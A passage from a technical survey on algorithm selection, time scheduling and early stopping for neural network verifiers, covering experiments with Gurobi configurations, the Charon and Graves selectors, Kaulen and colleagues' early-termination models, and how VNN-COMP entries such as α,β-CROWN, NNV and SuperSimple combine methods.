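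She computed features with two other MILP solvers. A CPLEX-based program gave 121 features, such as the size of the problem, the solution with the 0/1 requirement relaxed, and the progress of a short trial run. SCIP gave 146 features that don't require solving the problem, computed once before and once after simplifying it, and about 1,674 more from the log of solving only the root, before the search splits into cases. She then removed features that were constant, duplicated or missing from many logs, which left 81 CPLEX and 363 SCIP features. This removed more than 80% of the SCIP features, which isn't surprising when every query is about the same network.

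AutoFolio, the self-tuning selector described earlier, had 48 hours to find good settings. It trained on nine tenths of the queries and chose configurations for the remaining tenth, repeating this until it had chosen one for every query. In the table, "gained" counts the queries that a method solved and the single best configuration did not, and "lost" counts the reverse.

| Method | PAR10 (s) | Closed gap | Gained | Lost |
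|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best configuration | 16,482.6 | 0 | | |
| CPLEX features | 16,610.3 | −0.077 | 8 | 23 |
| CPLEX features, computing time ignored | 16,597.6 | −0.070 | 8 | 22 |
| CPLEX features, all in one group | 16,577.1 | −0.057 | 7 | 17 |
| CPLEX features, cleaned | 16,502.8 | −0.012 | 5 | 8 |
| SCIP features | 16,553.6 | −0.043 | 12 | 22 |
| True running times as features | 14,840.9 | 0.994 | 154 | 1 |
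| Virtual best | 14,830.8 | 1 | 154 | 0 |

None of the selectors that used real features beat the single best configuration. Another variant, trained on a smaller set in which each configuration was best equally often, scored −0.069. The selectors picked the fastest configuration on 29% to 32% of the 10,000 queries. Always picking the configuration that was most often fastest would have been right slightly more often, on 33%. Ignoring the time spent computing features barely changed the result, so that time wasn't the main problem.

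### Weak features or too little to gain?

Kareem considers three explanations: AutoFolio didn't work properly, the features were too weak, or the four configurations were too similar. The run with true running times as features tests the first explanation. It closed 99.4% of the gap, so AutoFolio can choose well when its input contains the answer. She concludes that the features were the problem. But true running times reveal even tiny differences between configurations, so this run can't show whether the features were too weak or the configurations were too hard to tell apart.

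The virtual best scores only 10% better than the single best configuration, mostly because both averages include the 1,496 queries that no configuration could solve. Each unsolved query counts as 96,000 seconds. The single best left 1,650 queries unsolved, which contribute 15,840 seconds to its average of 16,482.6, or 96%. The 1,496 queries make up 97% of the virtual best's score. Without them, the averages are about 2,494 seconds for the single best and 552 for the virtual best, a ratio of 4.5. That is below the smallest ratio in the 2015 selection competition, which was 10, but it still leaves room to improve on the single best.

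Most of the possible gain came from 154 of the 10,000 queries, which the virtual best solves and the single best configuration can't. These account for about 1,478 seconds of the 1,652-second gap between the two. To close the gap, a selector had to recognise these queries, with only about 139 of them in each training set, and choose a configuration that could solve them. The selectors solved between 5 and 12 of them, but failed on between 8 and 23 queries that the single best configuration would have solved.

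If each timeout counts as the 9,600 seconds it actually used, the average is 2,227 seconds for the single best, 2,211 for the selector with SCIP features and 1,905 for the virtual best. The selector therefore closes about 5% of the gap. The features had some value, but not enough to offset the penalty for leaving ten more queries unsolved than the single best did.

Running-time predictions were also rough. Kareem trained a separate model to predict the default configuration's running time. Its typical error was 0.69 with the SCIP features and 0.92 with the CPLEX features, compared with less than 0.5 in earlier work on MILP solvers. If these errors are powers of ten, as is usual in that work, the predictions were typically off by factors of about five and eight. They were accurate enough to tell a ten-second query from a three-hour one, but not to choose between two configurations that differ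 by a factor of two.

Kareem's data also change how König's portfolio result looks. With 9,600 seconds per query, Gurobi's default solved 7,342 queries, the best single configuration solved 8,350, and the four together solved 8,504. König also gave the default 38,400 seconds on one core, four times as long, and it solved 8,234. One tuned configuration solved 116 more queries than that with a quarter of the time limit. Running the other three alongside it solved another 154 and used up to four times the compute. Hydra had already found a configuration that did well on nearly every query, which left little for a selector to add.

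Kareem suggests repeating the experiment with a more varied portfolio, which would help to separate the two explanations. She also wanted to test a second network, mnistnet, but some of König's running times for it were missing. Her result therefore applies to four configurations of one solver on one network with a fixed ε.

### Predicting the answer

The same features were much better for predicting whether a query was sat or unsat. Kareem trained a random forest on half the queries and tested it on the other half. Without timeouts, the forest was right on 98% of queries with the SCIP features and 92% to 94% with the CPLEX features. When timeouts were a third possible answer, accuracy was 85% to 88% with SCIP and 73% to 79% with CPLEX.

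Of the 7,342 queries that Gurobi's default solved, 6,505 were unsat, so a model that always answers "unsat" would be right 88.6% of the time. The CPLEX model's 91.5% for that configuration is only slightly better, but the SCIP model's 98.3% is well above this baseline. On mnistnet, always answering "sat" would be right 70% of the time, and the models reached 95% to 97% with either feature set.

Most of the remaining errors are dangerous ones, in which the model labels a non-robust image as robust. For the default configuration, the SCIP model had an F1 score of 0.92, which combines the share of sat queries it found with the share of its sat predictions that were right. Together with the accuracy and the number of sat queries, this implies that the model missed about 60 of the 419 sat queries in the test half, or one in seven, and wrongly labelled only two or three unsat queries as sat.

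Some of the SCIP model's accuracy may come from queries that were already settled when it made its prediction. Its most useful features include the number of solutions found and the value of the best one. A solution here is a counterexample, so the query was already settled if SCIP found one while solving the root. Feature rankings don't show how often this happened, and Kareem doesn't report a test without these features.

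She suggests skipping queries when the model is confident enough, and notes that this would make the verifier unsound. A prediction is not a proof, however high the confidence threshold, and the verifier would report some non-robust images as robust. The predictions could still give a quick estimate of a network's overall robustness, but not a guarantee.

A tool can safely use the prediction to decide what to run, because a verifier still has to produce the answer and a wrong prediction only wastes time. The tool can spend longer on attacks first if the model predicts sat, and go straight to branch and bound if it predicts unsat. SATzilla similarly used its sat/unsat predictions to combine its running-time models. In Kareem's data, though, most sat queries finished quickly anyway, so more attacks would probably save little time, except perhaps for one configuration that solved some sat queries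 only near the time limit.

Predicting timeouts before the run worked less well. For the default configuration, the SCIP model was right on 84% of queries, while always predicting that the query would finish was right on 73%. Skipping every query with a predicted timeout would miss some that the solver could have settled.

### Choosing inside the search

A selector can also make many small choices during a single query. Charon does this. Greg Anderson, Shankara Pailoor, Isil Dillig and Swarat Chaudhuri presented the verifier in *Optimization and Abstraction* at the 2019 conference on Programming Language Design and Implementation. Charon first searches the input box for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property by enclosing the network's outputs in a geometric shape. If the proof fails, it splits the box and repeats both steps on each part.

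For each box, a learned policy chooses where to split and which enclosure to use, from fast but loose ones to slow but tight ones. The developers tuned the policy's parameters to reduce total solving time on training problems, using Bayesian optimisation, the approach behind SMAC. Some of the policy's input comes from the attack that has just run, so that input takes little extra computation.

A bad choice also matters less here than in Kareem's setting. If Charon picks an enclosure that's too loose for one box, it wastes one attempt and splits the box, whereas a selector that picks the wrong Gurobi configuration can waste the full 9,600 seconds. Charon outperformed three earlier tools (AI2, Reluplex and ReluVal), but they differ from it in more than the learned policy, so the comparison doesn't measure the policy's contribution.

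### Choosing among whole verifiers

Whole verifiers differ from one another more than four settings of Gurobi do. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on MNIST_fc, oval21 and 225 queries that they had constructed to be provably robust. The table shows how many queries each verifier settled correctly in six of the eleven groups. Marabou is an SMT-based verifier.

| Queries | Total | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
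|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired unstable neurons | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Small networks with a known exact robustness radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST_fc | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
| oval21 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

α,β-CROWN settled 249 of the 345 queries, more than any other verifier. Choosing the best verifier for each group, with no other information about the query, would have settled 269. Of the 20 extra queries, eight come from the small networks, six from MNIST_fc, five from oval21 and one from the paired neurons. This estimate is optimistic because the best verifiers were picked using the same queries they were scored on, but a selector that also chose well between queries in the same group could settle more. All runs used a 32-core CPU server,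 which puts verifiers that normally use a GPU at a disadvantage, so the best choices could be different on other hardware.

All five verifiers settled all 50 queries on a family of convolutional networks that shrink perturbations from layer to layer, but nnenum averaged 2 seconds and α,β-CROWN averaged 61. Much of the gain from selecting among whole verifiers may therefore come from simple rules about layer types and network size, which a selector can read from the network files. Troxell and colleagues dropped layer count and parameter count as measures of difficulty, but these counts may still help a selector.

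Kareem believed her work was the first to apply algorithm selection to neural network verification, and she proposed choosing among whole verifiers as a next step. It isn't clear whether anyone has since done so. Spek's Auto-Verify package can run four verifiers, and Troxell and colleagues compared five, but neither Spek nor Troxell's group trained a selector to choose among them.

### Graphs in software verification

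In software verification, researchers have built selectors that choose among whole tools, and have moved from counting program features to using the program's structure. Leeson and Dwyer (2022), in *Algorithm Selection for Software Verification using Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate why with two seven-line programs that differ only in the order of two statements. A loop ends after one pass in the first program but never ends in the second, so the second never reaches the claim after the loop. A bounded model checker, which follows loops only up to a fixed number of passes, can easily prove the claim for the first program but not for the second. Both programs have the same number of loops and variables, so a selector based on those counts has to pick the same tool for both.

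The number or share of unstable neurons can similarly hide dependencies between neurons. In Troxell and colleagues' paired-neuron queries, both neurons in each pair are unstable, but at least one is always active. A verifier that treats them separately has to consider the impossible case where both are inactive. PyRAT settled all 14 of these queries, and Marabou settled two.

Leeson and Dwyer's selector, Graves, turns the program into a graph. The nodes come from its syntax tree, and extra edges show the order in which statements run, how values pass between them and which functions call which. A graph neural network updates each node's numbers from its neighbours', learns which nodes matter most, and combines them all into one vector. A small network then uses that vector and the property type (such as memory safety or termination) to score each verifier. With ten verifiers and 8,330 problems,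 Graves solved 9% more test problems than the best single verifier. In Kareem's data, even the virtual best solves only 1.8% more than the single best.

*MFH* (Su, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds an intermediate step by first predicting which verification techniques suit the program, then looking for a verifier that implements them. On 1,413 test programs and ten verifiers, it picked a successful verifier 91.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for Graves. A baseline that always used the verifier with the best record for the property type succeeded 48.4% of the time, and a random choice succeeded 48.1%. A fixed choice shouldn't be that close to random when some tools are clearly better than others, so the baseline was probably weak, and beating it is little evidence that selection helps.

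With 20 verifiers instead of 10, the success rate of Su and colleagues' selector fell by only 0.8 percentage points. New kinds of program were much harder. The selector succeeded on only 31.2% of 1,021 programs from two competition categories missing from its training data, while CST, an older selector that did much worse on familiar programs, succeeded on 57.0%. Graves couldn't run on the new programs because they contained more distinct symbols than its network could handle. Su and colleagues attribute their selector's drop partly to calls that start and join threads, which were also missing from its training data.

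A new architecture could cause the same problem for neural network verifiers. The competition benchmarks contain so few networks that a selector could learn to recognise them without learning what makes a verifier fast, and a random split of the queries wouldn't reveal this. Graphs are also less convenient for networks than for programs. All images checked against one network share the same graph, so the selector would also need each neuron's bounds, which makes the graph as large as the network. Leeson and Dwyer already had to drop 13% of their programs because the graphs were too large for training on a 16 GB GPU.

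Su and colleagues improved their selector more by adding retries than by changing the model. When the chosen verifier failed, the selector lowered the scores of the techniques that verifier used and picked another. Its success rate rose from 91.5% to 97.2% after one retry and to 98.7% after two. But each retry takes time, and a selector that waits for the first verifier to reach the time limit has no time left for a retry.

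## How should time be divided among methods, and when should a run be stopped?

A sequential schedule gives each method a time limit and runs the methods one after another until one answers, so there is time to try another method if one fails. It needs only enough hardware for one verifier at a time, whereas a parallel portfolio needs enough to run all of them at once. It also needs no model to pick a method for each query, because every query gets the same sequence. Its designer must choose the order and the time limits.

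### Cheap methods first

Suppose an attack takes $c$ seconds per query and settles a share $p$ of the queries. Without the attack, a full verifier would need $T$ seconds on average for those same queries. Running the attack first adds $c$ seconds to every query and saves $T$ seconds on a share $p$ of them, so it lowers the average time when

$$c < pT$$

Take 100 queries, an attack that needs 2 seconds and settles 40 of them, and a verifier that averages 30 seconds over all 100. Whether the attack is worth running depends on which 40 queries it settles:

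| The 40 queries the attack settles are | Verifier's average on those 40 (s) | Verifier's average on the other 60 (s) | $pT$ (s) | Average with the attack first (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical for the verifier | 30 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| easy for the verifier too | 1.5 | 49 | 0.6 | 31.4 |
| hard for the verifier | 60 | 10 | 24 | 8 |

In the middle row the attack wastes time, even though it settles 40% of the queries in 2 seconds each. Knowing only the attack's success rate and the verifier's overall average, one would expect an average of 20 seconds in all three cases. This is why the builders of SATzilla looked at correlation when they picked their pre-solvers.

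The formula leaves out an effect of the time limit. With a limit of 100 seconds, the verifier has only 98, so it fails on any query for which it needs 99. Under PAR10, each such failure adds about 900 seconds. If one query in 100 needs between 98 and 100 seconds, the average rises by 9 seconds, which cancels most of the 10 seconds saved in the top row. The attack lowers the average in the same way whenever it settles a query on which the verifier would have timed out.

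With two fast methods, the one that settles more queries per second should go first. Say PGD takes 1 second and settles 30% of the queries, and bound propagation takes 4 seconds and settles 40%. Running PGD first takes $1 + 0.7 \times 4 = 3.8$ seconds per query on average, and running bound propagation first takes $4 + 0.6 \times 1 = 4.6$. Either order leaves the same queries for the verifier, and how many remain depends on how much the methods overlap. PGD settles only sat queries and bound propagation only unsat ones, so they never settle the same query, and 30% of the queries remain. If their successes were independent, 42% would remain.

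In their study of robust training, Kaulen and colleagues used a sequence of this kind to compare hundreds of training runs with less compute. They tried interval bounds, then a mixture of interval bounds and the tighter line-based bounds, then line-based bounds throughout, running each slower method only when the faster ones had failed. All three methods can only prove robustness, so the faster ones probably save time without solving many additional queries.

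### One after another or side by side

A schedule can do well without any prediction. For the verifiers from the opening section, one such schedule runs A for 10 seconds and then, if A hasn't answered, runs B for the remaining 90. The four queries take 5, 30, 10 and 8 seconds, an average of 13.25, which closes 0.982 of the gap on a single core. The selector in the opening example averaged 10.75 seconds, not counting the time to compute its features, so it would do worse than this schedule if computing them took more than 2.5 seconds per query.

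The 10-second allowance is suspiciously good because it was chosen with these queries' run times already known. A needs exactly 10 seconds for q3. With an allowance of 9, q3 would go to B and take 39 seconds, and the average would rise to 20.25. Allowances should therefore be set on training queries and evaluated on others.

Time-slicing runs the methods side by side on the same machine, each with a fixed share of it. A method that needs $t$ seconds alone and gets a share $s$ finishes after

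$$\frac{t}{s}$$

seconds. If A and B each get half a core, the four queries take 10, 40, 20 and 16 seconds, an average of 21.5. That is better than the 26.25 seconds for three equal shares, because C no longer takes a third of the core, and worse than the schedule.

However, slicing and scheduling can settle the same queries by the time limit. After 100 seconds, A and B have each run for 50 seconds under either equal slicing or a schedule that runs A for 50 seconds and then B for 50. The two arrangements would therefore score the same in VNN-COMP, but they take different amounts of time on individual queries. A query that A settles in 8 seconds takes 8 under the schedule and 16 under slicing, while one that only B settles, in 20 seconds, takes 70 under the schedule and 40 under slicing. A schedule is faster if one method settles most queries quickly, and slicing is safer if nobody knows which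 method that is, since it never takes more than $1/s$ times as long as a method running alone.

Running GPU verifiers in a schedule, one after another, takes less memory than running them in parallel, because only one program has to fit at a time. But a schedule spends time starting each method it tries, and it discards the work of any method that uses up its allotted time without finishing.

A schedule also stops at the first answer, so a wrong answer from an early method is final. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) measured how long software verifiers, which check the code implementing a network, take to answer. With a limit of 900 seconds, almost all wrong verdicts came in the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread fairly evenly over the whole period. Almost a third of the inconclusive runs also ended within seconds, and a schedule loses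 little time on those before moving to the next method. A short time limit for these tools would therefore cut off many correct answers and keep nearly all the wrong ones.

### Stopping a run that is unlikely to finish

On many benchmarks, verifiers built on branch and bound answer quickly or not at all. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on 500 queries about a small vision transformer, with the same ε as the frog query and a limit of 600 seconds. It answered 251 of them and used 41.86 GPU hours. The 249 unanswered queries, at 600 seconds each, account for 41.5 of those hours, so the answered ones averaged about 5 seconds.

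Kaulen and colleagues used a model that monitors the run and stops it when a timeout looks nearly certain, instead of a fixed time allowance. They built it for α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval (called Oval-BaB in Spek's experiments). They left out a fourth branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB, because nobody was maintaining its code.

The model's input consists of two kinds of feature. Static features come from the start of the run and then stay fixed:

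- the margin on the original image, and the margin that remains after the verifier's own attack has failed;
- the bounds from the initial incomplete method and, for α,β-CROWN and Oval, the improved bounds after optimisation;
- for VeriNet, the share of output constraints that its first linear program already settles;
- the number of unstable neurons.

Dynamic features describe the search so far. They include how many cases have been created and how many bounded, the fraction of cases proved, the current overall bounds, the depth of the search tree, the number of GPU batches completed and the time the latest batch took. For example, a lower bound that has hardly moved in a minute while the number of open cases keeps growing suggests that the run will time out.

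The verifier pauses every 10 seconds, which gives up to 59 checkpoints within the 600-second limit. Each checkpoint has its own random forest of 200 decision trees, trained on recorded runs to predict whether the query will time out. If the forest's score for "timeout" exceeds a threshold, the run stops and reports "unknown". Otherwise, it continues to the next checkpoint. Kaulen and colleagues set the threshold to 0.99, which in practice requires about 199 of the 200 trees to predict a timeout.

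### What early stopping saved

They tested the method on 11 benchmarks. Five consisted of the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in a test set, and six had 500 queries each, generated by the competition's rules. Adding up their results for each verifier gives:

| Verifier | Benchmarks | GPU hours without stopping | GPU hours with stopping | Answers without stopping | Answers lost |
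|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 11 | 325.8 | 71.4 | 5,785 | 17 |
| VeriNet | 10 | 433.7 | 131.8 | 4,558 | 18 |
| Oval | 6 | 312.7 | 38.9 | 3,005 | 6 |

Kaulen and colleagues report an average time saving of 64%, with each of the 27 combinations of verifier and benchmark weighted equally. The saving in total hours is 77%, because the benchmarks with the most timeouts take the most time and also allow the largest savings. In exchange, the verifiers lost 41 of 13,348 answers.

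The effect of early stopping varies a lot between benchmarks. On one called Marabou (also the name of a verifier), it cut α,β-CROWN's time from 51.7 hours to 2.5 and lost one answer of 193. On a small convolutional MNIST network, α,β-CROWN had answered 979 of 980 queries without early stopping, so the model had almost no examples of timeouts to learn from and little time to save. It saved 16 minutes and lost ten answers.

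A lower threshold stops more runs sooner. For α,β-CROWN over all 11 benchmarks, the totals are:

| Threshold | GPU hours | Answers lost | Extra time per extra answer, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 160 | |
| 0.9 | 48.9 | 41 | 7 minutes |
| 0.99 | 71.4 | 17 | 56 minutes |
| No stopping | 325.8 | 0 | 15 hours |

The last 17 answers took 15 GPU hours each. That may be worthwhile for someone who has to settle one particular safety property, but even the 0.9 setting seems to allow more time than needed for a rough picture of a network's robustness.

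These savings leave out the time needed to collect training data. Kaulen and colleagues ran every query to the end, recorded the features, and then simulated the stopping rule with five-fold cross-validation on each benchmark. A user with only the 500 vision-transformer queries would have to run 400 of them in full, which takes about 33.5 GPU hours, to save 8 hours on the other 100. That would save 19% of the total time, compared with 95% in the simulation. With 10,000 similar queries, the same 400 training runs would be enough to save more than 90%. Each forest trains in a fraction of a second, so Kaulen and colleagues suggest updating the forests as new results come in. Some runs would still have to continue to the time limit, because a user can't tell whether the model was right to stop a run without finishing it.

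Each model is also specific to one verifier on one benchmark, and one of its features, the time per batch, depends on the GPU. Kaulen and colleagues didn't test any model on a network it hadn't been trained on.

A shorter time limit needs no model, but the paper doesn't compare its models against one. Its figures allow a rough comparison on the Marabou benchmark, where each verifier answered only 11 to 15 queries after the first 10 seconds. With a flat limit of 10 seconds, α,β-CROWN would have used at most 1.4 GPU hours and lost between 11 and 15 answers. With its model at a threshold of 0.9, it used 1.7 hours and lost one answer, so the model picked out most of the slow queries worth waiting for. VeriNet's model did much worse, losing eight answers at the 0.99 threshold, about half of those that came after 10 seconds.

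A shorter time limit leaves some queries unanswered, but that may not matter if the aim is to compare networks, as Kaulen and colleagues found in their study of robust training. A limit of 100 seconds was enough on CIFAR-10, but they needed 250 seconds on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes.

### Why a timeout is easier to predict than a time

Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict the running time itself, with a single prediction from the features available after 10 seconds. They scored how well the predicted order of the queries matched the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For α,β-CROWN the score was 0.95 and 0.93 on two fully connected MNIST networks, between 0.59 and 0.76 on eight other benchmarks, and −0.37 on the last, where only one query had finished after the first 10 seconds. They concluded that the predictions didn't generalise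 well enough to be useful.

A selector would need even more, since it has to compare verifiers on the same query. Stopping is only a yes-or-no decision, it can be delayed until there is more evidence, and most queries are not close to the borderline.

For all three verifiers, the most useful features described the search tree, which doesn't exist until the verifier has started work. The initial bounds mattered mainly at the early checkpoints. The exception was α,β-CROWN on the two fully connected networks, where it spends the first 240 seconds on a MIP solver and the bounds and the attack's margin mattered most. The number of unstable neurons mattered little, probably because no verifier got near the bottom of the tree in 600 seconds. The margin on the original image was useful only for VeriNet, whose attack is weak. König suggests both the number of unstable neurons and the margin on the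 original image as features for selectors, so a model that must choose before the run lacks most of the information that was useful here.

König's dissertation adds no independent evidence for these results, because König states that its fifth chapter comes from the AAAI paper, and the text is nearly the same. A few figures for three benchmarks differ slightly, and the models catch 85% of timeouts on average in the chapter, compared with 84% in the paper. In both versions, the models wrongly stop 5% of the solvable queries that are still running after 10 seconds. The chapter omits the running-time predictions, the lower thresholds and the analysis of features, which appear only in the paper's supplement. Its conclusion is firmer than the paper's, since König writes that predicting exact running times for new queries seems impossible, while predicting timeouts is reliable.

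Kareem tried to predict running times in neural network verification in 2023, for Gurobi on one network. The results were rough, as were those in the paper, which claims to be the first such work its authors know of.

### Giving the freed time to another verifier

Stopping a run early can't produce a wrong answer, because the model can only end a run with "unknown". The share of images proved robust is still a valid lower bound, though slightly smaller. On the small convolutional network, the ten lost answers reduced it from 99.9% to 98.9%.

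A complete verifier is no longer complete if it gives up on queries based on a model's output. After an ordinary timeout, the user can raise the limit and try again. But a run stopped because of the model might have settled the query a minute later, and a longer limit doesn't help unless someone retrains the model for it.

The time saved by stopping runs early could be used to run other verifiers. On the oval21 benchmark, α,β-CROWN without stopping took 50.5 GPU hours and gave 210 answers. With stopping, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval took 7.6, 15.0 and 10.0 hours, so running all three on every query would take 32.6 hours. Running VeriNet and Oval only on the queries α,β-CROWN left unsolved would take even less. The saving isn't always large enough to run all three. On one of the fully connected networks, they would take 48.7 hours with stopping, compared with 31.4 for α,β-CROWN alone without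 it.

How many answers stopping a run and trying another verifier would add depends on how often the verifiers fail on the same queries. This correlation also determines whether a fast method is worth running first. The relevant measure is the share of abandoned queries that the next verifier settles, which may be much lower than its success rate on the whole benchmark.

A handover would also call for a different threshold. Suppose that after 60 seconds the model accurately estimates a 90% chance of a timeout. With a threshold of 0.99, the verifier keeps running, which is sensible if the machine would otherwise do nothing for this query. But if another verifier would settle 15% of such queries in the remaining 540 seconds, switching is better than staying with a 10% chance. The next verifier's model would need training for a limit of 540 seconds instead of 600, which only requires relabelling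 the recorded runs.

Nobody seems to have tested this combination of stopping early and switching on neural network verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues evaluated each verifier separately and mention algorithm selection only as future work. Their recorded runs would be enough for a first simulation, since all three verifiers ran on six of the benchmarks. For each query where α,β-CROWN's model led to an early stop, the simulation would check whether VeriNet or Oval had answered it within the remaining time.

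## How do competition entries combine methods?

Developers routinely combine several methods inside one tool, although switching between separate verifiers mid-query may be untested. Each VNN-COMP team describes its entry in the competition's yearly report. The combinations resemble the schedules, selectors and portfolios in the earlier sections, except that people usually make the choices by hand, often separately for each benchmark.

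### What a team decides in advance

Each team submits one tool, with its parameters and scripts that install it and run it on a given network file, property file and time limit. The team also picks one of three cloud machines of equal cost. The reports list one machine per tool, so a choice that helps one of the tool's methods can hurt another. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, on the 64-core machine without a GPU. In 2025, NNV moved to the machine with 32 cores and a GPU. Only its method with probabilistic guarantees uses the GPU, so its other methods have half as many cores as before.

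The organisers score each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, so every benchmark is worth at most 100, however many queries it has. One more answer adds 8.3 to a team's score on Cersyve, which has 12 queries about control systems, but only 0.09 on safeNLP, which has 1,080. A week's work on a small benchmark that a tool can't yet handle therefore adds more to its score than a week spent improving by a few per cent on a large one.

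In 2026 α,β-CROWN finished 65 points ahead of the runner-up, Vibecheck, and 39 of those points came from a benchmark of 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers. These networks use the sign function, which turns every number into +1 or −1. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary PGD attack has no direction to follow, and SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, settled none of the queries. α,β-CROWN settled 36, all by finding counterexamples, so its developers had probably adapted its attack to the sign function.

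Teams have known different amounts about the queries when setting parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Brix and colleagues report that participants in 2024 and 2025 fixed the parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues write only that the tool authors provided the parameters. Withholding the final queries limits tuning to particular images but does little to stop tuning to the networks, because participants propose and discuss the benchmarks from April to June and submit their tools in July. The ACAS Xu benchmark has no queries to withhold because it consists of ten published properties on 45 published networks.

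Teams can also practise on the evaluation platform, which returns a tool's results to its developers. In 2026 the organisers published the platform's code, so a team can rehearse the contest on its own server.

### The benchmark's name as a selector

Suppose a developer writes one settings file for each of the main track's 24 benchmarks, and the run script picks the file by the benchmark's name. This is a selector in Rice's sense, with the name as its only feature and a 24-row lookup table as the mapping $S$. The feature takes no time to compute, and it captures much of what makes queries differ, because the queries in a benchmark usually share an architecture, an input size and a time limit. But the selector can't treat two images on the same network differently.

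The gain from such a table depends on how the benchmarks group the queries. In the four-query example from the opening section, suppose q2 forms one benchmark and q1, q3 and q4 form another. The table then assigns B to q2 and A to the rest, which averages 10.75 seconds and closes 0.992 of the gap. If the benchmarks instead pair q1 with q2 and q3 with q4, the best table assigns B to the first pair and A to the second. Because q1 now has to use B, the average rises to 24.5 seconds and the table closes 0.936 of the gap.

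The 2026 rules, as Ladner and colleagues summarise them, leave unclear whether a script may use the benchmark's name. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to the benchmark, and Agate's developer made one such adjustment. A ban on using the name would be easy to get around, because a script can recognise a benchmark from the network file, and six of the 24 benchmarks contain only one network.

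Some teams choose a method based on a property of the queries. SobolBox normally searches for the extreme values of a network's outputs, but for benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs it switches to a discrete search that never reports "unsat". Teams can also skip benchmarks. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. Its developers entered it in 11 benchmarks, and it came seventh with no errors.

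### Inside α,β-CROWN

The winner of all three contests from 2024 to 2026 combines enough methods to be a portfolio of its own. It builds on CROWN, the line-based bound propagation described in the opening section, and uses α-CROWN to tighten the bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lines. When the search splits a neuron into cases, β-CROWN adds each case's assumption, such as that the neuron's input is negative, to the bound calculation with a multiplier β. Gradient ascent adjusts β to raise the lower bound on the margin.

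Cutting planes help when bounding neurons one by one is too loose. Suppose the search has shown that no counterexample exists with neurons 1 and 2 both inactive. In the MILP notation, where $z=0$ marks an inactive neuron, the verifier can then add

$$z_1+z_2\ge 1$$

to every remaining case. The constraint excludes no counterexample, and it may let the verifier prove some of those cases without splitting them further. α,β-CROWN can infer such cuts from cases it has already proved, or get cuts from a MIP solver. For smaller networks it can also give the whole query to a MIP solver, along with the bounds that α-CROWN has computed. As with MIPVerify, tighter bounds leave fewer neurons that need a 0/1 variable.

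Settings determine which of these methods run and for how long. According to the code page for *β-CROWN*, the paper that introduced the multipliers, a single text file holds all the verifier's parameters, and the developers supply many examples, including one for a residual network on CIFAR-10.

Zhouxing Shi, who co-led the α,β-CROWN team in 2024, published a configuration file, *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, for a benchmark about running power grids. It sets the verifier to start an attack from 100 points, spend up to 200 steps on the α slopes and 50 on each round of β optimisation, and bound 64 cases at a time. It also turns on a step that rewrites part of the network before verification. The file comes from research on functions such as sines and cosines, which these networks contain, and the team's competition settings may differ.

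CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers through one interface, uses the same arrangement. Its settings file on Frama-C's code server lists α,β-CROWN twice, once with no special configuration and once, labelled "ACAS", with a configuration file for ACAS Xu. The user picks which entry to run.

The α,β-CROWN team keeps its competition submission separate from the main version of the tool and asks people to use the submission only to reproduce competition results. The main version, run with default settings on a new network, may therefore perform differently from the winning submission.

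### Cheap methods first

NNV runs its methods one after another. It first simulates the network on a fixed number of inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it encloses the network's outputs with star sets, starting with a loose enclosure and moving to a tighter one if that doesn't settle the query. Finally, it tries exact analysis, where possible, until time runs out. The developers choose the starting enclosure for each benchmark based on the size of its networks and inputs, and on some benchmarks they start with the exact method.

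The same group at Vanderbilt also entered n2v, a Python successor to NNV that searches for counterexamples with PGD. On the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, where other tools found 72 counterexamples in total, NNV found 22 and n2v found 67. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs, NNV found all 47 and n2v found 38. NNV's sampling seems to cover a five-dimensional box well, though its exact analysis may have found some of the 47. Following the gradient, as PGD does, helps in a box with thousands of dimensions.

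On the two image benchmarks, NNV gave 173 unsat answers and n2v gave none. A tool with n2v's attack and NNV's proof methods would have settled 240 of the 400 queries, compared with 195 for NNV alone. Some of the 173 may come from the probabilistic method; Ladner and colleagues don't list which method produced each answer.

SuperSimple stops after the cheap stages. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a case. Kaulen entered it partly to find out which benchmarks have become too easy to tell good verifiers apart. Overall it settled 1,551 queries against 3,164 for the winner, and the benchmarks differ widely:

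| Benchmark | Queries | SuperSimple: sat | Unsat | α,β-CROWN: sat | Unsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware images) | 150 | 29 | 120 | 29 | 121 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 126 | 21 | 127 | 25 |
| Dist Shift | 72 | 8 | 53 | 8 | 64 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 662 | 161 | 662 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 38 | 54 | 47 | 139 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 59 |
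| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 127 |

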